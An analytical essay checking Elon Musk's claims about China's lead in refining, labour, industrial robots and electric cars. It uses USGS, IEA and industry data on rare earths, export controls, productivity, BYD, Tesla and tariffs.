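Musk's figure of 98% for gallium matches the USGS figure for 2023, which rose to 99% in 2025. He was less accurate about its use. Almost all solar panels are made of silicon, and Schnebele reports that 73% of the gallium Americans use goes into integrated circuits. Most of the rest goes into lasers, LEDs and similar devices, including a small share for solar cells.

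### The route of a rare-earth magnet

In February 2026, Musk said that American ore travels by train and ship to China and comes back as part of a motor. This was a fair account of the trade in 2022, but by 2026 the first step, sending the ore to China, was out of date.

The ore comes mainly from MP Materials' Mountain Pass mine in California. American mines produced about 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, 13% of the world total, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026), another USGS sheet. Exports of ores and compounds fell from 45,900 tonnes in 2022 to 14,000 in 2025. MP Materials had stopped selling to Chinese customers by November 2025 (Kitco, *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*, 2025).

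Refining is harder than mining because the 17 rare earths are chemically so alike. Refiners dissolve the ore and pass it through a long series of solvent tanks, each of which separates the elements slightly more. American output of refined compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to 8,900 tonnes in 2025. Magnets mostly need neodymium and praseodymium, which companies usually sell together as NdPr. MP Materials (2025) reported producing 721 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the third quarter of 2025, 51% more than a year earlier. Higher output in the United States and Malaysia helped reduce China's share of rare-earth refining from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026).

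Magnets that must work at high temperatures also need small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which are much scarcer outside China. MP Materials planned to begin commissioning a plant for the two metals in mid-2026 that would produce about 200 tonnes a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025).

The next steps are to turn the oxide into metal, alloy it with iron and boron, and press and bake the powdered alloy into magnets. MP Materials makes the metal in Texas and expected to start commercial magnet production there at the end of 2025. China still makes around nine tenths of the world's magnets, and magnet making will probably be the slowest step to move elsewhere. The IEA estimates that by 2035, existing and planned refineries outside China could handle about two thirds of the rare earths mined outside China, while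 planned magnet factories could use only a third. Only one company outside China supplies equipment for a process that improves magnets' performance, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

As Musk said, most of the magnets Americans use arrive inside motors and other finished goods, so trade figures for rare earths don't include them. The United States imported only $165 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, a small sum for a material that many factories need.

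### Export restrictions in 2025 and 2026

China has used its position in refining to restrict exports. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed licences to sell seven rare earths abroad, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more, on battery materials, and on foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths. The United States has long applied the same kind of rule to semiconductors, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out.

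China suspended the October controls for a year after President Xi Jinping met President Trump in South Korea. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. After another summit in May 2026, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium and neodymium. It did not repeat its 2025 statement that China would "effectively eliminate" the controls, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026). In June China put ten American companies, including MP Materials, on its export control list.

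The April licence requirements led some carmakers to cut production or stop it temporarily. Musk told investors that month that the magnet controls had affected Optimus and that he hoped to get a licence, Fortune reported. By 2026, dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA. The agency estimates that full enforcement of the October rules would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure measures the production that depends on these materials, not the expected loss. By comparison, BOFIT puts China's 2025 exports of the restricted goods at a little over $11 billion.

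China's near-monopoly on gallium gave it less control than its share suggests. China banned all gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. Yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to an estimated 25 tonnes, at an average price about 30% higher. Canada, Japan and Germany had supplied two thirds of American imports in the years before, and the United States uses only 19 tonnes a year, which would fit on one lorry. A ban aimed at a single country is hard to enforce when other countries can still buy and resell. The suspension now runs to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items* explained that the suspension never covered American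 military users, to whom China still refused to sell goods with both civilian and military uses.

### How long China's control would last

A buyer who loses Chinese supply can draw on a stockpile, use something else or wait for a new plant.

Stockpiles are cheap because the quantities are small. The IEA puts the net cost of holding stocks of 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier. The United States announced a stockpile called Project Vault early in 2026. Its earlier plans were modest. The government's 2025 list of possible purchases included 300 tonnes of NdPr oxide, about five weeks of MP Materials' output.

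Johnston writes that substitutes exist for many uses of rare earths but generally work less well. Schnebele finds no effective replacement for gallium chips in many defence applications.

New plants take years to build and bring into production. Tesla broke ground on a lithium refinery near Corpus Christi, Texas, in May 2023 and had begun refining by the time of the interview, less than three years later. American rare-earth refining, located beside a working mine, also took about three years to grow from almost nothing to 8,900 tonnes. Replacing China's share of a whole industry takes much longer. The IEA expects the leading country's share of rare-earth refining to fall to 70% by 2035, but only if companies finish their planned projects on time.

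China's control over rare earths is therefore strong for several years and will weaken after that if someone pays for the alternatives. Carmakers should be able to afford them, since rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value and tripling their price would make a car 0.1% more expensive, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). The link from premise 2 to premise 4 is also weaker as a result, because cheap refined rare earths give a Chinese carmaker almost no price advantage. Refining helps China win in finished goods mainly if China withholds supplies from its rivals. Batteries are a partial exception, since tripling the price of their minerals would add about 5% to the price of an electric car.

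### Price floors, public stakes and Tesla's refineries

When Collison suggested in the interview that "nothing's really happening" about this dependence, Musk replied, with some understatement, that some things were being done. In 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials and guaranteed it a price of $110 a kilogram for NdPr for ten years. The market price averaged $69 that year. If prices stayed there and the company kept producing at its late-2025 rate, the guarantee would cost the government about $120 million a year.

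Price floors protect a refinery from a sudden fall in Chinese prices, but they are an expensive way to attract investors. The IEA modelled a typical rare-earth refinery outside China and found that price support raised its annual rate of return by 2.4 percentage points for $18 million a year. An upfront cash grant raised the return by 1.3 points for $3.5 million a year, which is nearly three times as much per dollar.

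Advanced economies committed around $65 billion of public money to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but much of it has yet to reach the projects. In June 2026 the G7 countries agreed that by 2030 no single country outside the group should control more than 60% of the supply of rare earths and magnets. If the target refers to world supply, the IEA's projection of 70% in 2035 implies that they will miss it.

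Finding buyers may be the harder problem. Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* counts more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the United States, but describes the market as slow. James Litinsky, the head of MP Materials, told investors that most projects now being promoted "simply will not work at virtually any price". He would gain if investors believed him, but BOFIT cites a similar worry from Oxford Economics that subsidies could create surplus capacity that stays more expensive than China's.

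Besides the lithium refinery, Tesla has built a plant in Austin that processes nickel for cathodes, the positive electrodes of batteries. Musk called it the only cathode refinery in America and said the two plants were the largest nickel and lithium refineries outside China. The nickel claim is hard to believe if he meant nickel refining in general, given the size of Indonesia's industry. But making cathodes is useful, because planned cathode capacity outside the dominant supplier is only about a third of projected lithium mining.

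### Workers, costs and Chinese prices

Musk thinks the United States needs Optimus robots to build refineries because the country has too few people to do the work. When asked why humans could not do it, he said, "You can, you just run out of humans." People built Tesla's own refineries, which is evidence against his view.

The workforces are also small. American rare-earth mines and mills employ 670 people, copper mines and plants 13,000, and alumina and aluminium producers 30,000. Tripling all three would add fewer than 90,000 workers, equal to less than 0.1% of employed Americans. Musk's argument would be stronger if it were about specialised skills, and the IEA does list a lack of skilled workers among the obstacles. But a robot designed for simple, repetitive tasks would not supply the experience of engineers who know how to separate rare earths.

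Refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, according to the IEA. It attributes the higher running costs mainly to raw materials, energy, smaller scale and plants that run below capacity. Caldwell, Baglino and Price-Wright (2026) argued in *Energy, Minerals, and the Physical Stack Behind AI*, a podcast for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that having suppliers close together matters more than labour costs. Robots could still help with construction, where wages are a larger share of the cost.

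A shortage of workers explains little of the low output of American aluminium smelters. They can make 1.31 million tonnes a year but made 660,000 in 2025. The owner of a large smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, shut it in 2022 because electricity had become too expensive. A 50% tariff on most imports helped raise the American price by 39% in 2025, but output still fell slightly.

Environmental rules have slowed some projects. Rare-earth ore often contains radioactive thorium, and separation at Mountain Pass stopped in 1998 after repeated wastewater spills. Permits are still slow in many places. Yet Musk said that Tesla's refineries have no toxic emissions, and the speed of construction at Corpus Christi suggests that the rules need not stop a cleaner process, at least in Texas.

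Low Chinese prices are the more persistent threat. Mountain Pass reopened after China restricted exports in 2010 and prices soared, but prices later fell and its owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. The price of NdPr oxide dropped from $124 a kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024, just as MP Materials was starting to refine. Chinese companies often build too much capacity and suffer for it themselves, so low prices are not necessarily a deliberate attempt to hurt foreign rivals.

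Copper mines normally pay smelters a fee to process their ore, but China has built so many smelters that they compete for too little ore, and the benchmark fee for 2026 is zero. China has 12 of the world's 20 largest copper smelters, and nearly 90% of its copper smelters buy ore on the open market, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University. Smelters outside China now run at less than 70% of capacity, compared with about 85% in China, and they increasingly depend on selling by-products. Robots could reduce their wage bills but would not bring back the fee.

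## Population, working hours and productivity

Premise 3 rests on Musk's claims that China has more people, that they work harder and may be more productive, and that America's birth rate is low. He is right about population and probably right about working hours. But the average American worker produces far more than the average Chinese worker, and China's birth rate is now well below America's.

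### How many workers each country has

China had 1,405 million people at the end of 2025, according to its National Bureau of Statistics, 4.1 times as many as the United States, which had about 342 million. China has 851 million people of working age, which Chinese statisticians define as 16 to 59. That is 4.4 times the US figure of roughly 195 million.

China has about eight times as many factory workers as the United States, so Musk could have made a stronger claim about headcount than he did. Chinese manufacturing companies employed 104.8 million people at the end of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024), while American manufacturers employ about 12.8 million. The robot counts in the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* imply a Chinese total nearer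 120 million, perhaps because that total includes self-employed people and small workshops.

A large population does not make a country a manufacturing power. India has slightly more people than China but about a tenth of its manufacturing value added. Chinese industry has also grown recently without adding workers. Its industrial companies employed 0.8% fewer people in 2023 than in 2018, yet their revenue was 28.6% higher, before adjusting for inflation.

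### Working hours

Employees of Chinese companies worked an average of 48.2 hours a week in June 2026, according to Trading Economics' *China Jobless Rate Rises More than Expected* (2026). American factory employees work about 40 hours, and the average for all American private-sector jobs, including part-time ones, is about 34. The Chinese figure covers only urban companies, not farmers or civil servants, but comparing it with the American factory figure is reasonable. Chinese factory employees probably work about 20% longer than American ones.

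Chinese law sets a standard week of 40 hours and limits overtime to 36 hours a month, which makes the legal maximum just over 48 hours a week. The national average is almost exactly that, so many people must be working longer than the law allows.

Musk attributed the difference to work ethic. In the interview he compared America to a sports team that has won for so long that it has become complacent. Data on hours can't show whether he is right, because low basic pay also gives factory workers a strong reason to accept overtime. The motive hardly matters for his argument, since a factory gets the extra hours either way.

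Chinese careers are shorter, however. The official retirement age will be 60.5 for men and 50.5 for women in manual jobs at the end of 2026, and the government is raising both gradually. Assuming two weeks off a year, a Chinese woman who works 48 hours a week in a factory from age 20 to 50 will work about 72,000 hours, compared with 90,000 for an American who works 40 hours a week from 20 to 65.

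### Output per worker

Musk's suspicion that the Chinese are more productive contradicts his own numbers. If China has four times as many people as the United States and three times the industrial capacity, it has three quarters as much capacity per person. Because the Chinese work longer hours, the ratio per hour worked is even lower. He might have meant output per factory worker, but China has eight times as many factory workers, so its capacity per worker would be less than 40% of the American figure.

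The actual gap is even wider. The table's figures for Chinese manufacturing value added are based on China Briefing's *China Manufacturing Tracker 2025*. The hourly figures are calculated from assumed annual hours of 2,400 in China, 2,000 in American factories and 1,800 across the American economy. They are rough, particularly for the whole Chinese economy, where many people work outside urban companies.

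| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in work, 2025 | 725 million | about 163 million | 4.4 |
| Factory workers, 2023–24 | about 105 million | about 12.8 million | 8.2 |
| GDP per worker at purchasing-power prices, 2025 | about $57,000 | about $190,000 | 0.30 |
| GDP per hour at purchasing-power prices, 2025 | about $24 | about $105 | 0.23 |
| Manufacturing value added per worker, 2024 | about $45,000 | about $227,000 | 0.20 |
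| Manufacturing value added per hour, 2024 | about $19 | about $113 | 0.16 |

Chinese factories use about ten times as many hours of labour as American ones to produce between 1.6 and 3 times as much. The value-added figures understate Chinese productivity because Chinese goods are cheap. But even on gross output, the measure most favourable to China, an American factory worker produces nearly three times as much as a Chinese one.

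China's output per worker is catching up with America's. It rose 6.1% in 2025, partly because the number of people in work fell by about nine million while the economy grew. If that pace continued and American output per worker grew 2% a year, China would still need about 30 years to match the American level at purchasing-power parity.

### Why averages mislead about cars and electronics

National averages are a poor guide to which country will sell the most cars, because a country's wages depend on average productivity across its whole economy, and its exporters are often much more productive than that average.

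Chinese manufacturing wages averaged 113,594 yuan in 2025, or about $16,000, according to Trading Economics' *China Average Weekly Hours*. American factory pay averages about $74,000 before benefits, 4.7 times as much. American workers also produce about five times as much value, so labour costs per dollar of value added are similar in the two countries, at roughly 35 cents. China's private companies pay less than the wage figure suggests, so the true Chinese cost is probably lower. A Chinese factory that matched its American rival's productivity per worker would still pay close to Chinese wages, so its labour cost per unit would be little more than a fifth of its rival's.

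Productivity varies greatly between Chinese industries. In the 2023 census, revenue per worker was about $270,000 at carmakers and their suppliers, about $215,000 at electronics companies, and $61,000 at clothing companies. Revenue includes the cost of bought materials, so these figures exaggerate what workers add, but the ranking is probably right. Clothing workers and tens of millions of farmers lower the national average productivity without making Chinese cars less competitive.

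Even so, the average Chinese car worker doesn't appear to be more productive than the average American. China built 30.1 million vehicles in 2023 with 5.6 million workers at carmakers and parts makers, or about five vehicles per worker. American companies built about ten per worker. That comparison overstates the American lead, because American car plants import many of their parts, while Chinese plants buy most of theirs at home. The best Chinese plants do compare well with American ones. Tesla's factory in Shanghai has roughly as many workers as its older one in Fremont, California, and builds considerably more cars. Musk may have been generalising from factories like the one in Shanghai.

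### Birth rates, youth unemployment and immigration

Mowshowitz's objections to premise 3 concern Chinese birth rates, immigration to America and what he calls China's "massive youth unemployment".

Musk is right about fertility. Chinese women were having an average of 1.1 children each in 2024, according to Caixin Global's *China's Population Decline Accelerates as Births Hit Modern-Era Low in 2025* (2026). The American figure is about 1.6, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration. China had 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths in 2025. The United States had about 3.6 million births, so China, with four times the population, had only 2.2 times as many babies. The Chinese government is paying couples to have children, but Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) notes that the one-child policy, which ended in 2015,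 has left fewer women of childbearing age.

Musk is nearly right that American fertility fell below replacement in about 1971. It did so in 1972 and has stayed below almost ever since. Fortune (2024) reported that the rate was the lowest since records began in the 1930s, and Musk said at the time that America was "trending towards extinction". Yet the American population has grown by about 65% since 1971, because of immigration and because the large generation born after the Second World War was still having children. Musk was also right that American deaths will soon exceed births. Deaths in China already exceed births by 3.4 million a year.

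But low Chinese fertility will take a long time to help the United States. China's working-age population fell by 6.6 million in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). If it kept falling at that rate and the American working-age population stayed level, China's would still be four times as large in 2035. The 14.7 million Chinese children born in 2019, nearly four times the American number, will not turn 18 until 2037. The much smaller generation born since then will not start to make up most new workers until the 2040s. Mowshowitz's point therefore has little effect on a forecast about the next ten years.

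Youth unemployment in Chinese cities was 16.3% in April 2026, about three times the overall rate. The American rate for people under 25 is around 10%, though the definitions differ. China's high rate could support Musk's warning, since factories might still hire these people. But many of them are graduates who don't want factory jobs, much as very few Americans, according to Musk, want to work in refineries. The International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to keep driving Chinese demand for robots, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

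Immigration is the strongest of the three objections, at least in principle. China receives so few immigrants that BOFIT calls the effect of migration on its population negligible. The United States could admit millions of workers, but has recently chosen not to. The Census Bureau estimated that net immigration halved from 2.7 million in the year to mid-2024 to 1.3 million in the year to mid-2025, and expected it to keep falling.

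Immigration could not close a gap of more than 90 million factory workers, but it could easily supply enough people for particular industries. One month of immigration at the 2025 rate would more than cover the extra workers needed to triple employment in American rare earths, copper and aluminium. Musk is therefore right that America can't match China in total headcount, but America can find enough people for refineries, as Mowshowitz says.

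### Production engineers and suppliers

Patel asked Musk whether China's main advantage was its abundance of skilled labour, which is a better argument than population. Musk said yes, but the reason he gave was that China has four times as many people.

Skill matters more because the hard part of manufacturing is getting a new production line to work. Engineers have to design the tools, find out why one part in fifty is faulty and persuade a supplier to change a mould within days. They learn this through practice, and Chinese engineers have had far more of it over the past twenty years because their companies have opened far more factories. In 2017 Tim Cook, as chief executive of Apple, said that China's tooling engineers could fill several football fields while America's might not fill a room.

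China's many suppliers are part of the same advantage. China had 4.05 million manufacturing companies at the end of 2023, while the United States has about 240,000 with employees. The Chinese total included 455,000 makers of metal products and 429,000 makers of general-purpose machinery. Many Chinese manufacturers are tiny, and the average across the sector is 26 workers, but an engineer who needs an unusual gear can probably find several firms nearby that will make one. Musk said Optimus will take longer than usual to reach high output because almost none of its parts come from a catalogue and "there is not an existing supply chain".

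This version of premise 3 survives most of the objections. It explains why India, with as many people, is far behind China, and why Chinese factories can lead in some industries although average productivity is low. It also changes the remedy. Training engineers takes years, but the United States could bring in experienced ones from South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or China itself. In September 2025, however, American immigration officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many were specialists installing equipment, and Hyundai said the raid would delay the plant by at least two or three months.

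Musk agreed with Patel that Optimus would make up for the shortage of skilled labour. But he guessed that the third version could do only 10% to 20% of the human work in a Tesla factory, "maybe more". That would free some workers for other jobs without increasing the number of tooling engineers.

### Industrial robots already in factories

Musk concluded that America can't win with people but "might have a shot at the robot front". Humanoid robots are still a small business, but factories have for decades used industrial robots, mostly mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble.

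Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. American factories installed almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. Installations also grew faster in China, by 20% compared with 12% in the United States. At the end of 2024, China had about two million robots in use and the United States had 393,700, according to Control Design's *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025).

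China's lead in robot installations varies by industry. Carmakers in China installed 78,900 robots in 2025, about six times as many as the 13,500 in the United States. Electronics companies installed 96,400, compared with about 3,000 in the United States, according to preliminary figures from the International Federation of Robotics. Metal and machinery companies installed about 26 times as many in China as in the United States. These industries make the motors, gears and circuit boards that go into robots, so automating them directly affects who can build robots cheaply.

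In 2024, the United States had 307 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, and China had 166. Older articles rank China higher because the International Federation of Robotics had put it at 470 for 2023, using a much smaller estimate of its factory workforce. The federation corrected the figure because of new Chinese labour data. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the better data but wrote that it would change how people judge China's strength in robotics (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

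China is closing this gap as well. Its robot density grew 17% in 2024 and North America's grew 4%, and at those rates China would overtake the United States around 2030. It will probably take longer, since both countries installed about 30 robots per 10,000 factory workers in 2025 and China's density is rising faster largely because few of its robots are old enough to scrap. Density also depends on the number of factory workers, so layoffs raise it even when factories buy no robots. Relative to manufacturing value added, China has about three times as many robots as the United States.

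Equal installation rates count against Musk's hope. American factory wages are nearly five times China's, so a robot that replaces a worker should pay for itself much sooner in America. If American factories still buy no more robots per worker than Chinese ones do, something other than the supply of robots must be holding them back. One likely obstacle is fitting the robot into a production line, which often costs more than the robot itself and requires engineers that America lacks. New factories are also easier to automate than old ones, and China has been building more new ones.

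Government policy may be another reason. The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. An industry body has an interest in praising state support, but her view conflicts with Musk's doubt that government can do much. The American trade group A3 is now asking for a similar strategy, including a federal robotics office and tax incentives.

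China also makes more of its own robots than the United States does. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025, down from 57% because foreign suppliers grew faster. American factories buy mostly from Japanese and European companies. One of the largest, Germany's KUKA, belongs to the Chinese appliance maker Midea.

Humanoids could improve America's chances if they need much less engineering than mechanical arms, because a robot that can use tools made for people would not need a production line designed around it. America would not have to match China's headcount either. If a humanoid could work 8,000 hours a year and produce as much per hour as an American factory worker does now, two to six million of them would be enough to raise American manufacturing to China's present level, depending on whether it is measured by value added or gross output.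 America would also need the buildings, machines and materials for them. Musk thinks production of the third version of Optimus could reach a million units a year. But no humanoid can yet work that productively, and Chinese factories, which already buy nine times as many ordinary robots as American factories do, could buy humanoids as well.

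## Electric vehicles: market share, trade barriers and profits

Musk uses cars as his example of premise 4, the claim that strength in energy, refining and labour leads to strength in finished goods. China builds nearly three quarters of the world's electric cars, but Chinese carmakers make little profit on each car and sell almost none in the United States. Their cost advantage also comes less from electricity, ore and workers than Musk's argument implies.

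"Electric car" here covers battery-electric cars, which run on a battery alone, and plug-in hybrids, which also burn fuel. BYD, China's largest carmaker, sells both. Tesla sells only battery-electric cars, so comparing the two companies' electric-car totals favors BYD.

### Exports in 2025 and 2026

Chinese vehicle exports were already surging when Musk predicted a "massive flood of Chinese vehicles." China's electric-car exports doubled in 2025 to more than 2.5 million, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). They reached 4.6 million in the first ten months of 2026, up 130% on a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's NEV exports hit 606,000 units in October, up 140% year-on-year* (2026). China exported 9.3 million vehicles of all kinds in those months, so about half were not plug-in vehicles.

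Patel had asked about growing Chinese electric-car production, but weak demand at home has also driven exports. Chinese retail car sales fell 22.4% to 16.7 million in the first eleven months of 2026, according to 智通财经's *乘联分会：11月全国乘用车市场零售171.7万辆 同比下降22.9% 环比增长4.2%* (2026). In the first half of the year, exports rose 65%, but total car output still fell about 6%, according to the IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026). Electric-car exports more than doubled, offsetting the whole drop in electric-car sales at home. By October, Chinese output of electric vehicles was 13.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times.

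Foreign demand also helped: fuel became more expensive during the 2026 energy crisis, and electric-car sales roughly doubled in Australia, Brazil, India, South Korea and Vietnam. Even so, more than a million of the electric cars that China exported in the 18 months to June had not yet been registered abroad. Some were still at sea, but the IEA thinks the number is too large for shipping times alone to explain. Dealers may have to discount the rest.

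Chinese exporters have done best in countries with no large car industry to protect. Outside China, Europe and the United States, Chinese imports made up 55% of electric-car sales in 2025, up from about 10% in 2021.

### BYD, Tesla and China's share

BYD passed Tesla in battery-electric cars in 2025, before Patel said in the interview that it was "reaching" Tesla's volume, and it has stayed ahead. The BYD figures for 2026 are based on *BYD's November sales surpass 500,000 vehicles, hitting a 2026 high* (Monika, 2026), and the Tesla figure is from *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (Lambert, 2026).

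| Passenger cars sold | BYD battery-electric | BYD plug-in hybrid | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.26 million | 2.29 million | 1.64 million |
| January–September 2026 | 1.63 million | 1.45 million | 1.32 million |

BYD's lead grew over the summer. It sold nearly 800,000 battery-electric cars in the third quarter, 17% of the world total, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in *A kínai BYD maradt a világ legnagyobb elektromosautó-beszállítója a harmadik negyedévben* (Ancsy, 2026). Tesla's 486,532 would be about 10% of that total.

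All of BYD's growth came from abroad. Its overseas sales rose 83% to 1.68 million in the first eleven months, while its sales in China fell by a quarter, according to *比亚迪重回月销50万辆！海外大涨、纯电领跑* (周, 2026). When petrol cars are counted too, BYD was the world's fourth-largest carmaker in the third quarter, up from seventh a year earlier. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei put BYD's sales for the quarter at 1.32 million, about half of Toyota's 2.66 million.

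China's share of the whole industry depends on the measure used. The table combines IEA figures with a battery count by the South Korean firm SNE Research. One of the IEA figures comes from GreenTech Lead's *Global EV Sales to Hit 23 mn in 2026*, and the battery count comes from 储能世界's *全球EV电池市场* (2026).

| Measure | China's share of world |
|---|---|
| Electric cars, by location of factory, 2025 | about 73% |
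| Electric cars sold, by nationality of carmaker, 2025 | 60% |
| Battery cells, by location of factory, 2025 | over 80% |
| Vehicle batteries in use, seven largest Chinese makers, January–October 2026 | 73.6% |

The gap between 73% and 60% comes partly from foreign companies that build cars in China and partly from unsold cars. China also had a larger share of the world market for plug-in hybrids (73%) than for battery-electric cars (62%) in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *China exports 550,000 NEVs in November, up 93.5% year-on-year* (2026).

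By output, then, China dominates electric cars on any of these counts.

### Why Chinese electric cars cost less to build

The IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025) compared the cost of building a small SUV in several countries in 2024. It found that battery-electric cars cost over 30% less to produce in China than in advanced economies, and that the battery accounted for about a third of the difference.

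Chinese battery cell prices are on average over 30% below European prices and over 20% below American ones, according to the IEA's *Changes in global car industry raise key questions*. The battery, motor and other powertrain parts account for nearly 40% of the gap for the whole car. The rest comes from everything else, including the body, interior and assembly.

The IEA attributes the gap mainly to scale and to vertical integration, which means making parts in-house. A large factory spreads the cost of its tools over more cars, and a company that makes its own parts keeps the profit a supplier would have made. When the bank UBS took apart a BYD Seal in 2023, it estimated that BYD made about 75% of the parts itself and had a 25% cost advantage over established Western carmakers. Carmakers in China that buy parts can often buy them nearby. The IEA counts 26 battery factories in Shanghai, compared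 with one each in Detroit and Nagoya, Toyota's home region.

Chinese companies also develop cars faster. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in 2024 that Chinese electric-car makers took about 20 months to develop a new model, compared with about 40 for established carmakers. With a shorter project, companies spend less on engineers' pay and can use newer, cheaper batteries in the finished car.

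Subsidies explain some of the gap, though probably less than half of it for BYD. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, estimated that the Chinese government supported the industry with about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023. More than half of that was rebates and tax exemptions for buyers, which also helped Tesla's sales in China. In 2024 the European Commission put BYD's subsidies at 17% of the value of its exported cars. Adding 17% to a cost of $21,000 gives about $24,600, well below $30,000.

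Wages and energy prices come lower in the IEA's ranking. This is a problem for Musk's argument, because they are the factors closest to premises 1 and 3. Refining, the subject of premise 2, affects the cost of the battery, but mineral prices have only a small effect on the price of an electric car. The IEA also found a similar cost gap for petrol cars, which need almost no battery minerals.

So the car industry supports premise 4's conclusion better than its reasoning. China did go "all the way to the finished product", but mainly because of its suppliers, large factories and experience designing cars. Cheap power and metal may have helped attract those suppliers. The IEA's cost comparison can't show whether they did, because it measures what a car costs now, not how the industry developed.

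### Batteries and charging

In batteries, China comes closest to controlling an input that others cannot replace. CATL, the largest maker, had 38.4% of the world market in the first ten months of 2026 and BYD had 15.6%, according to 储能世界. South Korea's three main suppliers together had 12%, down four percentage points from a year earlier.

A European or American carmaker could still buy cells from South Korean or Japanese companies, several of which have factories in America. Those companies would find it harder to replace the Chinese materials inside the cells. China makes about 85% of the world's cathode material and more than 90% of the material for anodes, the negative electrodes. South Korea, Japan and Indonesia could supply some of the rest, but the IEA says their combined capacity falls short of demand outside China. It expects China's share of electric-car production to fall to just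 under 60% in 2035, but its share of anode material to still be nearly 90%. China may therefore keep its power over rival carmakers even if it loses its lead in making cars.

China also has a technical lead in batteries. The IEA (2026) credits Chinese battery makers with innovations that cut prices. It also notes that higher-voltage batteries allow faster charging, and that the fastest cars recharge in under ten minutes. BYD has built 12,165 of its own fast-charging stations in China, according to 每日车讯CarDaily's *比亚迪10月销量超49万辆，再夺中国车企销冠* (2026). Western carmakers once brought their technology to Chinese partners, but some technology now moves from Chinese companies to Western ones. Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot and Jeep, bought a stake in the Chinese company Leapmotor and sells its cars abroad. Tesla has a better claim to lead in driver-assistance software, though Chinese companies compete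 hard there too.

### The price war and who earns the profits

In May 2025 BYD cut the prices of 22 models by up to 34%, and rivals followed. Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution", meaning everyone works harder and nobody gains, and have campaigned against it since. They summoned carmakers to Beijing, and in June 2025 seventeen companies promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. Some had been taking much longer, in effect borrowing from their suppliers to fund discounts. Since October 2025, a revised competition law has barred large companies from using their position to delay payments to small ones.

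The campaign has not restored profits. El Español's *BYD afianza su dominio frente a Tesla* (October 2026) reported that the Chinese car industry's profits were down 15% from a year earlier, although its revenue was up 8%. BYD made a net profit of 22.3 billion yuan on revenue of 566.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a margin of 3.9%. Its net profit was about $1,000 per vehicle, though this includes profits from its other businesses, such as making phone parts.

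Tesla, the American leader in battery-electric cars, also had a low margin, about 4% in 2025. Toyota, the most profitable large carmaker, sells few battery-electric cars. Its margin was about 10% in the year to March 2025, and its profit of roughly $31 billion was about seven times what BYD is earning this year. China does not dominate in the sense of having the largest share of profits.

Exports could raise profits. Chinese companies can charge more abroad, which the IEA gives as one reason they expanded there. BYD's profit rose 28% in the third quarter as its overseas sales grew. But if the million unsold cars force dealers to cut prices, the price war will have spread overseas.

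### Tariffs, quotas and the American market

The IEA's cost figures give a rough idea of which tariffs can keep Chinese cars out. If a car costs 100 to build in an advanced economy and 70 in China, a tariff of t raises the Chinese car's cost to 70 × (1 + t), which equals 100 when t is 43%. With the 35% cost gap the IEA gave in 2026, the break-even tariff is 54%. The table applies the first calculation to American and European duties. The European rates, which the EU set in October 2024 for battery-electric cars, include its ordinary 10% duty.

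| Destination and carmaker | Duty | Cost after duty (local car = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 0% | 70 |
| EU, Tesla's Shanghai factory | 17.8% | 82 |
| EU, BYD | 27% | 89 |
| EU, SAIC (owner of MG) | 45.3% | 102 |
| United States, any Chinese-made car | 100% | 140 |

These figures leave out shipping and assume that every company has the average cost advantage, though BYD's is probably larger. Even so, they show that European duties reduce BYD's advantage without removing it, while the American tariff is more than twice the break-even rate of 43%.

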